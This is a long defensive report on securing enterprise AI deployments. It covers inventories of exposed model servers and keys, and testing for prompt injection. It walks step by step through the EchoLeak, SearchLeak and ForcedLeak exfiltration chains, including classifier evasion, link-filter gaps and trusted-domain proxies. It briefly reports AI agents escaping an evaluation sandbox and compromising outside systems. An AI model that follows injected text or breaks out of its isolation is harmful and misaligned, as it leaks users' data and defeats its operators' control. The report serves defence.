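# Overlooked security vulnerabilities in enterprise AI deployments: finding and closing them before an incident

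## The parts of an enterprise AI deployment and where its new weaknesses come from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. An enterprise AI deployment connects such a model to a company's documents, mailboxes and business software, so that staff can ask it questions or hand it work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the system to include the model, the instructions around it, the document search, any stored memory, the links to other software, the monitoring and the people who run it. This wide definition matters for security because a model that only writes text can produce something false or offensive, but once it has access to a mailbox it can also send a customer's file to a stranger.

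The subject covers both attacks on an organisation's AI systems and harm that those systems do with no attacker involved. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps and acts through software without approval of each step. The AIUC-1 Consortium warns, in a briefing summarised in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, that an agent with too much access can do damage in ordinary operation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a far more serious case, in which OpenAI's agents got past the isolation around an internal evaluation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

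Criminals' use of AI to write phishing emails, fake a voice or build malware is outside this report's subject. A faked call from the chief executive is a real danger, but a company would face it even if it used no AI. Press coverage often combines such threats with weaknesses in a company's own AI systems. *Prompt injection to deepfakes* (Shivam), for example, covers faked video calls, stolen chatbot passwords and hijacked agents in a single article.

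### One email through an insurer's assistant

An invented insurer with 2,000 employees has an AI assistant that reads customer email, searches the claims archive, writes to the ticket system and prepares payments, which a claims clerk must approve. It processes 200,000 items of text a day: emails, attachments, passages from the archive, ticket notes and results from other programs. One morning a policyholder writes to report a burst pipe and attaches a plumber's invoice for £1,840.

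The email lands in a shared claims mailbox. The controlling program, which is ordinary software, collects it through a connector, a standing link to the mail service. The connector uses a stored access token that lets the program into the mailbox without a password. The insurer's mail filter has already checked for malware and forged senders, but a sentence in plain English triggers neither check, so anyone who knows the address can get any sentence they like into the mailbox.

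The program then searches the claims archive and gets back the policy, two earlier claims and a builder's letter. This step is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): searching a document store and giving the results to the model along with the question. The search runs under the assistant's own account, a non-human identity (an account that belongs to software). Without a further check, it returns whatever that account is allowed to read, including files that the clerk handling the claim has no right to see. The archive also contains documents written by outsiders, such as the builder's letter, which a clerk scanned after it came by post three years ago.

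The program now assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for this answer. The context starts with the system prompt, the insurer's standing instructions. After that come the task, the email, the invoice, the archive passages and a description of each tool (a function the model can call, such as opening a ticket). The context therefore combines text from the insurer's management, a policyholder, a plumber and a builder. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), an agent of this type receives it as one continuous sequence, in which only markers distinguish system instructions, user requests and tool outputs.

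The model computes a likely next token from that text, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. The answer consists of a summary for the clerk and a request, in a fixed format, for two tool calls. One opens a ticket, and the other prepares a payment of £1,840 to the account number on the invoice.

The model only writes that request. The controlling program reads it and carries it out with the assistant's credentials, perhaps over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The result of each call goes back into the context and the model runs again, so the assistant can take several steps in a row. The payment waits in a queue for a clerk's approval. If the clerk's screen shows the model's summary and an amount but not the invoice, the clerk has little chance of noticing a changed account number.

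The last part is the log entry. If it records only a time, a tool name and the word "success", it will look the same whether or not the account number came from text an attacker planted in the email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that failed calls deserve attention, because an attacker will probably need several tries.

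### Why the model has no dependable boundary

Everything in that story depends on the model treating the system prompt as instructions and the plumber's invoice only as information. Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a badly written web form that pastes a customer's entry straight into a command lets the customer write their own commands. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the customer's entry separately, so the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. If someone types SQL into the surname field of the insurer's claims form, the database searches for that text as a surname and finds no match.

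Processors have a comparable protection. They can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that data stored there cannot run as a program. Every major operating system has supported this for more than 20 years. In both cases, a fixed rule determines what counts as a command, and the attacker's text cannot change that rule.

A language model has no such rule. According to David C, a model only ever predicts the next token from all the text so far. The system prompt and the email go through the same computation. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight, which makes the model more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee it. Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else, as in David C's example of a job applicant who hides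 an order to approve the application inside a CV.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction outside the system prompt would not solve the insurer's problem, because the assistant has to act on the many legitimate requests in customers' emails, such as "please send the confirmation to my new address". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that agents often need to take up new instructions mid-task, for instance from a tool's description, and that no deterministic mechanism yet decides when that is safe.

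Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) made the first formal measurement of the problem in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*. They gave models an ordinary task, such as judging whether a passage about a product launch was positive or negative, and added a harmless, unrelated request, such as asking for the name of a group of crows. The model should answer "murder" if the request is among the instructions, but not if it is in the passage. The score is the share of requests that a model ignores in the passage, counting only those it answers when they are among the instructions. A model that answers 100 requests among the instructions, and still answers 40 of them when they are in the passage, scores 0.6.

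The test set held 9,160 examples, and none of the models tested separated the two well. Rewording the prompt or training the model further either changed little or made the model less useful. The paper also describes a simulated mail assistant that, without being attacked, sent a confirmation because an email asked for one, even though its instructions forbade it to act on requests in emails.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but newer work still finds the boundary unreliable. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internals of four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and found that the models' representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text sounds than on the marker around it. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested seven models and found that resistance to blatant hijacking often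 does not carry over to attacks that make small wrong changes in an otherwise proper answer. On language tasks such as question answering, with three attempts allowed, a model specially trained against prompt injection gave way to a baseline set of attacks with fixed goals in 3.2% of cases, and to attacks aimed at an incorrect version of the legitimate answer in 36.7%. The second type of attack is more worrying for the insurer, because a claim summary with one wrong account number looks correct.

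Researchers disagree about whether a dependable boundary between instructions and data is possible. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn both into the same type of internal vector without enforcing a separation. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a different design, which rotates the vectors that stand for data so that data and instructions enter the model in different forms. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its original training, and the altered models got better separation scores, though these don't guarantee a dependable boundary. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), there is still no widely adopted way to separate data from instructions in language models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI,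 which has a commercial reason to be optimistic, wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

For someone running a deployment now, it makes little practical difference whether the problem is impossible to solve or just unsolved. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, finds that existing defences partially reduce the risk. It also notes that the studies used different agents, attacks and criteria, so their figures can't be combined into one success rate. Even a low error rate produces regular mistakes at high volume. If the insurer's model mistook data for an instruction only once in 100,000 items, it would make an average of two mistakes a day at 200,000 items a day, before any attacker started looking for wording that causes them.

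David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that has more authority than the person addressing it and may be talked into using that authority on their behalf. On this view, the insurer should plan as if any stranger who can send an email might get the assistant to do whatever its tools allow.

### Three groups of threats

Much of what can go wrong at the insurer is older and easier to fix than prompt injection, which gets most of the attention. It helps to sort the threats by how much of each is new.

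Some weaknesses are new in kind. The main one is that an assistant can treat text it reads as orders, which also makes memory poisoning possible. Many assistants keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences. Microsoft defines memory poisoning as an outsider getting unauthorised instructions or false "facts" into those notes, which the assistant then treats as legitimate. The damage therefore outlasts the email or web page that caused it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case known as SpAIware, in which text from an untrusted website or document got into the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app then sent the user's subsequent conversations to a server the attacker controlled. At the insurer, one planted note saying that a certain repair firm needs no second check could affect every later claim from that firm.

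Memory poisoning is arguably new because the stored text can act as a standing instruction, which a false entry in an ordinary database cannot do by itself. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) instead lists it among existing failures that agents make worse, and people have tampered with stored data for as long as it has existed.

Other threats are older weaknesses that now appear in AI deployments. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list exposed endpoints (servers that outsiders can reach), vulnerable software components and tampered model files. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, released a list of risks for AI agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it includes leaked or inherited credentials and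 compromised plugins.

At the insurer, this might mean a test server that a developer left open to the internet, or the mailbox token sitting in a shared code folder. Security teams know how to close a server and replace a token. But the loss can be larger with AI, because credentials that used to open one system may now open email, the archive, tickets and the payment queue. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make a similar distinction, counting a general software weakness as an AI matter only where the language model changes the route of the attack or its effect.

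AI also makes old mistakes easier to exploit, especially files shared too widely. For example, a spreadsheet of staff salaries might sit unnoticed for years in a folder that all 2,000 of a company's employees can open. An assistant that searches every folder its user can open will reveal the figures when someone asks what managers earn. The remedy is to correct the folder's permissions. Training the model against prompt injection would not help, because the model is working as intended.

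In practice, weaknesses from different groups combine. A planted email does little harm if the assistant can reach little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that show this overlap. All of them involve a failure to control where information may flow, and at least six also involve a component with more permission than it needed. Sorting the weaknesses is still useful because it shows which ones the insurer can fix completely. It can close the server, replace the token and correct the folder, but it can only contain the harm from instructions hidden in text.

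### What counts as an incident

People discussing AI security in public use "attack", "breach", "vulnerability" and "incident" almost interchangeably, and then cite figures about one as figures about another. This report uses four terms to distinguish them.

| Term | Meaning | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone could use to make a system do what its owner forbids | A sentence in an email can change the account number on a prepared payment |
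| Exposure | A vulnerability within reach of people who might use it | The assistant reads mail from any sender |
| Demonstrated attack | Someone has shown that the attack works, in a test | A hired tester changes the account number on a dummy claim |
| Incident | An event that costs the organisation data, money or control, or puts them at real risk | A clerk approves a real payment to a thief |

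Deciding what belongs in the last row takes some care. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that a forbidden action is not a security violation if the system blocks it before execution. That seems right when a fixed rule blocks the action, as when a payment tool refuses any account not already on the policy. But if a thief's email changes the number on a real claim and a clerk happens to notice, the money was at risk, and the insurer should record an incident even though it lost nothing. The word "attack" also needs care. The paper calls its eleven cases real-world attacks, and they do concern real products, but its account of SpAIware explains how the flaw worked and names no victim.

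OWASP (2026) describes its August list of risks for applications built on language models as grounded in thousands of real-world security incidents, but some of those "incidents" may be flaws that nobody has ever exploited. ReversingLabs reports that the 7,714 underlying records came from a database of AI harms and from public vulnerability databases, which can include unexploited flaws.

Prompt injection topped that list for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says the count understates the risk because teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if attackers were finding easier ways in, such as stolen tokens and open servers, or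 if companies with incomplete logs never learned that an incident had started with a sentence in an email.

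## Finding every AI system, server and key in use

The insurer's security team would naturally start its inventory of AI systems by asking each department what it uses. The answers will be useful but incomplete. Only the claims department can explain what its assistant is for and who depends on it. But a clerk who pastes letters into a free translation site may not report it, either because they don't think of it as AI or because they know it breaks the rules. The personnel department may not have noticed that its software supplier added a summary button in the spring. Nobody will mention the model server that a contractor set up for a trial two years ago and left running.

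The team therefore also needs records that don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Most companies already have five such records or can easily produce them.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which AI services' web addresses the company's devices contact | Private phones and home computers; usually the text that staff typed |
| Sign-on logs | Tools that staff open with a work account, or allow into their mailbox or files | Accounts that staff open with a private email address |
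| Expense claims | Paid subscriptions | Free tools, and tools that staff pay for themselves |
| Cloud bills | Rented graphics processors and metered use of models | Machines the company owns, and cloud accounts outside its billing |
| Scans of the company's own internet addresses | Servers that answer strangers | Servers at addresses missing from the list, and servers that only insiders can reach |

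### Four places where AI systems hide

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval, and network traffic is the best place to start looking for it. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 security professionals, 31% look for unapproved AI tools by reading logs afterwards, 27% use a gateway that checks web traffic as it passes, and 21% can't detect such tools at all. Netskope, which sells these gateways, distributes the report, but the figures are plausible because they reflect poorly on the respondents.

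Only 12% of the respondents said their tools could reliably tell a personal account from a company account on the same AI service. Both accounts use the same web address, so a log of addresses can't separate them, but the company's contract covers only the company account. Comparing the devices that contact the service with the list of staff who hold a company licence partly solves the problem. If 60 people at the insurer use a chatbot and 40 have licences, at least 20 are using it without a company licence. The comparison won't detect a licence holder who also uses a personal account.

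AI features inside software the company already buys are harder to find, because the traffic goes to the supplier's usual address, staff sign on as before, and no new expense claim appears. Better evidence is in the software's administration settings, the supplier's release notes and the renewal invoice, which may have a new line for an AI add-on. Many suppliers also publish a list of subcontractors that handle customers' data, and a newly added model company is a strong clue. A feature that runs on the supplier's own model and costs nothing extra will appear in neither the invoice nor the list, so whoever administers the software has to check the settings after each major release.

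Business units also build their own agents, often with tools that need no programming. The platform they use normally keeps a list of these agents, and the sign-on logs show any that have their own account. An agent that runs under an employee's account looks like that employee, although unusual activity, such as opening 300 files at three in the morning, may reveal it. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 23% of respondents described their organisation's use of agents as shadow deployment. That figure is partly guesswork, since 32% also said they could not see what agents do.

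Data from cloud accounts is better evidence here than opinion. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports that, among more than 1,200 organisations monitored by the security company Orca, 56% of those using AI had agent-building software in production. The data covers only what Orca's customers run in the cloud, so it would miss an agent on an analyst's laptop.

Model servers set up for trials usually show up first on the cloud bill, as a charge for a graphics processor that no current project explains. A trial on an office desktop computer won't appear there, so the team also needs a list of the software installed on company machines. Even that list can miss things. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that Ray, a common framework for AI computing, often arrives as a package inside a Python environment rather than as an ordinary application.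 It recommends searching developers' machines, containers (self-contained bundles of software) and cloud AI infrastructure.

Each system needs an entry that lists its owner by name, the account it runs under, the data it can read, the tools it can call and the keys it holds, including the access tokens in its connectors. The entry should also state whether text from outsiders can reach the system and whether it answers requests from the internet. Systems with no owner should be dealt with first, because nobody is updating them.

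The team can estimate how many AI tools it has missed by comparing two records. Suppose expense claims show 15 paid AI tools, and the network logs had already picked up 10 of them. The logs then catch about two-thirds of paid tools. If the logs list 40 tools in all, and catch free tools at the same rate, the true total is about 60, of which the team has found 45. This estimate is rough, because staff may use free tools mainly on their phones, where the logs are less likely to record them. In that case the total is higher.

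### Model servers without a login

A forgotten server matters most when strangers can reach it. Ollama is free software that runs language models on a company's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. A developer who wants to use the model from a second computer might change one setting so that Ollama accepts requests from the network. Anyone on the internet can then use the model unless a firewall or a separately added login blocks them, because Ollama has no built-in login.

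SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study published in January 2026 with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Far fewer were open on any one day. About 36% of the servers appeared only once, and most of the observations came from about 23,000 that kept reappearing.

A stranger who finds such a server can use it to write spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. If the server also searches a document store, the stranger can ask it what the documents contain. SentinelLABS rates servers that can call tools as the most severe risk, and 48% of the servers advertised that ability. That figure includes any server whose software supports tool calls, whether or not anyone had connected a mailbox or database to it.

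The study also shows why a company can't rely on scanning its own addresses. By one classification, 56% of the servers were on telecom networks, which include home connections. The insurer's scan would miss a server in an employee's spare room, even if it held claims files. A scan can also miss a server at the company's own addresses if it checks the wrong port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found more than a quarter of exposed Ollama servers on a port other than the usual one. A scan of the insurer's addresses should therefore try all 65,535 ports, which takes longer but needs no new equipment.

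Attackers are also looking for AI systems. The security company GreyNoise ran decoy AI servers between October 2025 and January 2026 and recorded 91,403 attack sessions, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Analysts judged that most of these sessions were reconnaissance, so the figure doesn't indicate how many break-ins occurred.

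In May 2026 the research firm Cyera disclosed a flaw that let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory, including keys and other users' conversations. Ollama's developers had released a fix in February but hadn't labeled it a security update in the release notes (NewMaxx, 2026), so many operators didn't know they needed it. Cyera estimated that 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed. That is hard to reconcile with Censys (2026), which counted 294,000 internet addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The totals depend heavily on how each firm counts, but the rise in Censys's own counts is probably real.

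### Langflow and code that runs during a check

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Users can add their own Python code, so a Langflow server has to run code that people send it. This is dangerous if the server accepts code from unauthorized people, as versions before 1.3.0 did because of a flaw, CVE-2025-3248.

Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2025) explains how an attacker could take over a Langflow server. The server had an address for checking whether code was valid, which required no login and accepted only import statements and function definitions. Langflow executed the definitions as part of the check. Defining a function doesn't run the instructions inside it, but Python immediately runs some other parts of the definition, such as the expressions that set default values. An attacker could put commands in those parts, and the server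 would run them.

The security company Horizon3 found the flaw. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) published the details on 9 April 2025, after someone else had released a working attack. On 5 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Censys then found 1,156 Langflow servers on the internet. About 31% ran a vulnerable version, 25% ran the repaired one and 44% didn't reveal their version, so between 31% and 75% were vulnerable a month after the details became public.

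Owners who installed the repair but left the server on the internet soon had to install another. Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* describes another flaw that let strangers run code without a login, in versions before 1.10.0, and reports that Censys had found about 7,000 exposed servers. Censys lists 18 registered flaws in Langflow between 2024 and 2026, four of them on CISA's list. Given that record, the insurer should put any Langflow server behind a firewall or a company login and treat updates as a second line of defence. Staff who work from home would then have to connect through the company's private network, a minor inconvenience.

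### Ray clusters and a flaw that its makers dispute

Ray is software that spreads large computing jobs over a cluster of machines, and AI teams use it to train and run models. It is designed to run code that users submit. Its developers assumed that owners would keep it inside a trusted network, so for years it had no built-in login. Anyone who could reach a cluster's control page from the internet could run programs on every machine in the cluster.

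The first known ShadowRay campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024, with victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. Oligo Security, which uncovered the campaign, called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through weaknesses in AI infrastructure.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. The two Oligo researchers pieced it together from job histories on exposed control pages and from the attackers' public code repository. The attackers first sent a harmless test job to many addresses. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a server the attackers controlled, revealing that it was open. The attackers then used Ray's own scheduler to start their programs on every machine in the cluster, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, and used captured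 clusters to search for new ones.

Besides stealing computing power, the attackers copied database passwords from the settings of running jobs. One compromised server was linked to 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could reach this archive, but not that they took it.

The owners had little reason to notice because the attackers used only about 60% of the processors and named their programs after ordinary system processes. On at least one cluster, Ray's control page showed no graphics processor activity while nearly 24 gigabytes of graphics memory was in use. Administrators can look for this mismatch.

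GitLab, which hosted the attackers' code, removed it on 5 November 2025. Five days later the attackers were operating from GitHub, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and includes decoys. It covers exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised.

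Three days after their report, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, announced a built-in login in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025). When the login is on, the cluster refuses any request that doesn't carry a shared secret. Administrators of some clusters have to copy that secret to each machine themselves. Saglam wrote that the login would become the default in a later release. In version 2.52.0 it was off by default, according to the original text of NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US vulnerability database. The registry later withdrew that entry, partly because, under Anyscale's security model, the open default isn't a flaw. The entry for the original weakness, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), was still labeled "disputed" in August 2026.

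This dispute complicates an inventory because many security scanners compare a program's version with a list of repaired versions, and no repaired version exists for this weakness. A fully updated Ray cluster can pass such a scan while strangers are running code on it. The insurer's team has to test directly whether the control page can be reached from outside the network, and Anyscale offers a free tool for this. Updating still matters because in August 2026 CISA confirmed that attackers were using a separate Ray flaw, which version 2.52.0 repairs.

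### Stolen model keys

A company that uses a model over the internet identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters that its software sends with each request. The provider charges the key's owner, no matter who sent the request. Developers often leave keys in shared code, configuration files or the settings of running programs. Woo found at least one AI key or similar credential in an insecure place at 29.5% of the organisations that use AI.

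LiteLLM is a gateway server that passes requests to several model providers, so it holds a key for each. Censys reports that attackers are exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that they can use without logging in, and that one compromised gateway exposes the keys to every provider behind it. An inventory that lists only applications would miss these keys. The inventory needs a separate line for each key, showing which program uses it, where it is stored and who can cancel it.

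A thief can use a stolen key for their own work or to produce phishing emails in bulk. They can also sell access to it through a relay server, which adds the key to customers' requests before passing them to the provider. The customers pay the thief a low price, while the provider bills the key's owner the full price. Security companies call this LLMjacking. A stolen key may also give access to stored files or a company's customised models, depending on what the provider keeps under that account.

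The cloud bill is often the first sign of a stolen credential. Suppose a thief uses one of the insurer's cloud credentials to rent eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the cloud price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so running all eight around the clock would cost the insurer $576 to $768 a day. If nobody checked until the monthly invoice arrived, the total would be roughly $17,000 to $23,000.

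A bill is much less useful for detecting theft when the thief takes over machines the company already rents. One cluster in the second ShadowRay campaign would cost more than $3 million a year at on-demand prices, or about $8,200 a day. An owner who rents such a cluster around the clock pays the same amount whether or not a cryptocurrency miner is running on it, and might notice only that jobs take longer.

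Small thefts can also go unnoticed in normal use. The insurer's assistant processes 200,000 items a day, and an extra 5% from a thief would look like ordinary variation. The same traffic would be obvious on a key left over from a finished trial, which should show no use. This is a good reason to give each application its own key and check usage daily. Other signs of theft are charges for a model the company has never used, or heavy use at night. A spending limit caps the loss, but the insurer's assistant will also stop working if a genuine surge in claims reaches the limit.

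### Banning tools or providing one

An inventory will find tools that nobody approved, and the company then has to decide whether to forbid them or offer something better. Cybersecurity Insiders' survey figures don't support its claim that bans often drive use underground. In the survey, 10% of respondents say their organisation prohibits agents and 23% report shadow use, but each respondent chose one description of their organisation, so the two figures cover different organisations. The question was also about agents, not the chatbots that most staff would use. Testing the claim would require following the same staff before and after a ban, including on their own phones.

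The insurer's own logs wouldn't settle the matter either. A 90% fall in traffic to a chatbot's address after a ban could mean that staff had stopped using it or that they had switched to using it on their phones.

A ban is also imprecise at many companies. In the same survey, 42% could only block or allow an AI application as a whole, and 19% could set different rules for file uploads and chat. A company that can't tell accounts apart has no easy way to allow its own account on a service while blocking private ones.

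An approved tool keeps at least some use on accounts that the company can monitor and that its contract covers. The company has to pay licence fees, and the tool is another system that can search the company's files, including any that too many people can open. It also has to do what staff wanted from the unapproved one. If the insurer's approved assistant can't translate a letter, the clerk will probably go back to the free site.

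I expect most companies would do better to provide an approved tool for everyday work and impose outright bans only where one mistake would do serious damage, such as when an unapproved agent can write to the payment queue.

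## Testing whether outside text can command an assistant

With the inventory finished, the insurer's security team knows which AI systems read text from outsiders. The team now has to test whether that text can make any of them do something the insurer forbids.

Google (2025) distinguishes indirect prompt injection from the direct form, in which attackers type their instructions into the assistant themselves. A customer uses the direct form when he gets the insurer's public chatbot to offer a refund. With the indirect form, a plumber can hide an instruction in an invoice and attack the claims assistant without having an account on it.

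The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That year, Perez and Ribeiro described attacks that make a model carry out a different task or reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Greshake's team used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

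### Three conditions for theft

To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to have access to private data, read text that the attacker can influence, and have some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same security problem wherever all three conditions are present.

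The insurer's claims assistant meets the first two conditions by design, since its job is to compare customers' emails with the claims archive. The third is easy to overlook because an assistant that can't send email may still be able to show a picture in its answer, which the employee's browser loads from a web address. If that address ends in a customer's policy number, the browser sends the number to whoever owns the server when it requests the picture, even if no picture exists there.

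The team can record which of the three conditions each system in the inventory meets and start with the systems that meet all three. But the conditions describe data theft, and some other attacks don't require all of them. To change the account number on a payment, an attacker needs only an assistant that prepares payments and reads an email from the attacker. Blocking every route by which data could leave the company would not prevent this.

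### How EchoLeak worked

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make the assistant send confidential data to a stranger. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from published information, without running their own tests.

The attack begins with an email that contains no malware, so ordinary mail filters deliver it. The email does nothing until Copilot's search adds it to the context. To make that likely, the researchers filled the email with passages on topics that staff often ask about, such as parental or sick leave, and put the attack's instructions in each one. When an employee later asked about leave, Copilot would retrieve the attacker's email along with the company's own files. A rule against using outside mail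 to answer questions about internal matters would have stopped the attack at this step.

Microsoft had a classifier, a model that flags suspected injections in incoming text. The researchers worded the instructions in their email as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. The classifier classified the email as normal business correspondence and let it through. Copilot then followed the instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its context and putting it into a web address.

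The next control was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes in Markdown, a text-formatting language that allows two ways of writing a link. The address can come directly after the link's text, or at the end of the document with a label pointing to it. Microsoft's filter covered only the first way. The researchers used the second, and the link stayed in the answer. At this stage, an employee would still have had to click on it.

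An image removed the need for a click, because browsers fetch images automatically and the filter had the same gap for images as for links. As soon as the answer appeared, the employee's browser would request the image and send the stolen data with the request.

Another control was Copilot's content security policy, a list that tells the browser which websites a page may load material from. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include Microsoft Teams, and one Teams address would fetch any other web address passed to it. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the data appeared in the attacker's log.

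The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. The instructions had also told Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer showed that the email was the cause. The best evidence would have been a logged network request to the Teams address with another address inside it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. Aim published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete theft of data from a working product, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer, and no victim is publicly known. Willison finds EchoLeak less novel because he has seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products, though the others he describes needed a click.

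The link filter and the browser's list were ordinary software, and either could have stopped the leak even if the attacker fully controlled the model. They failed because the filter missed one link format and the list included an address that should not have been there. Microsoft could fix both flaws completely. It could also retrain the classifier, but someone would then look for another harmless-sounding way to phrase the email.

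### The pattern returns in SearchLeak and ForcedLeak

About a year after the EchoLeak fix, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that also exploits a trusted Microsoft address. Taler found it while working at the data security company Varonis. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link contains text for the search box, and Copilot treats that text as instructions as soon as the page opens. Filters that check a link's domain would let it through because the domain is Microsoft's.

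In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned image code into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. Browsers display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser had already sent the image request. The browser's list of permitted websites included Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives. Bing therefore passed the data on, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

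Subject lines can be useful to an attacker because some contain login codes that stay valid for several minutes. Taler says the attacker could also have reached files and calendar entries the victim had access to. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, fixed it on its servers and reported no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

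SearchLeak also shows why labelling emails and documents as untrusted isn't enough. The attacker's words arrived in the search box, where text normally comes from Copilot's user. A company testing an assistant should therefore include any link that can fill in a question for the user.

Taler advises users to inspect links before clicking, which is weak protection when the link leads to a real Microsoft page. More usefully, he advises security teams to look for Copilot search links that contain code or instructions about image addresses, and to treat any permitted website that fetches addresses for other people as a route through which data could leak.

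ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents made by Salesforce, which sells software for keeping customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected organisations using Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a public web form into sales leads. An attacker could hide instructions in the form's description field, which holds about 42,000 characters (ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, 2025), far more than a genuine enquiry needs. The text could then stay in the customer database until an employee's routine request led the agent to read it.

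This attack also used a trusted address to get data out. A domain on Salesforce's list of permitted websites had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5, BeyondMachines reports. Anything the agent sent there passed the check. The security company Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. By 8 September Salesforce had recovered the domain and restricted its agents to approved addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

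Aim, Varonis and Noma all benefit from alarm about AI security. Noma, for example, had recently raised $100 million for a platform that protects agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. This commercial interest is a reason to doubt their predictions about how much damage such flaws will do, but there is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed and fixed them.

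In August 2026, Microsoft patched CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that let a web page plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory, according to United Nations University.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Very few organisations are publicly known to have fallen victim to prompt injection. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) put the confirmed number at a handful in May. This low figure is more believable because Darktrace sells email security and would benefit from a higher one. Microsoft knows of no victims of EchoLeak or SearchLeak, so neither adds to the count.

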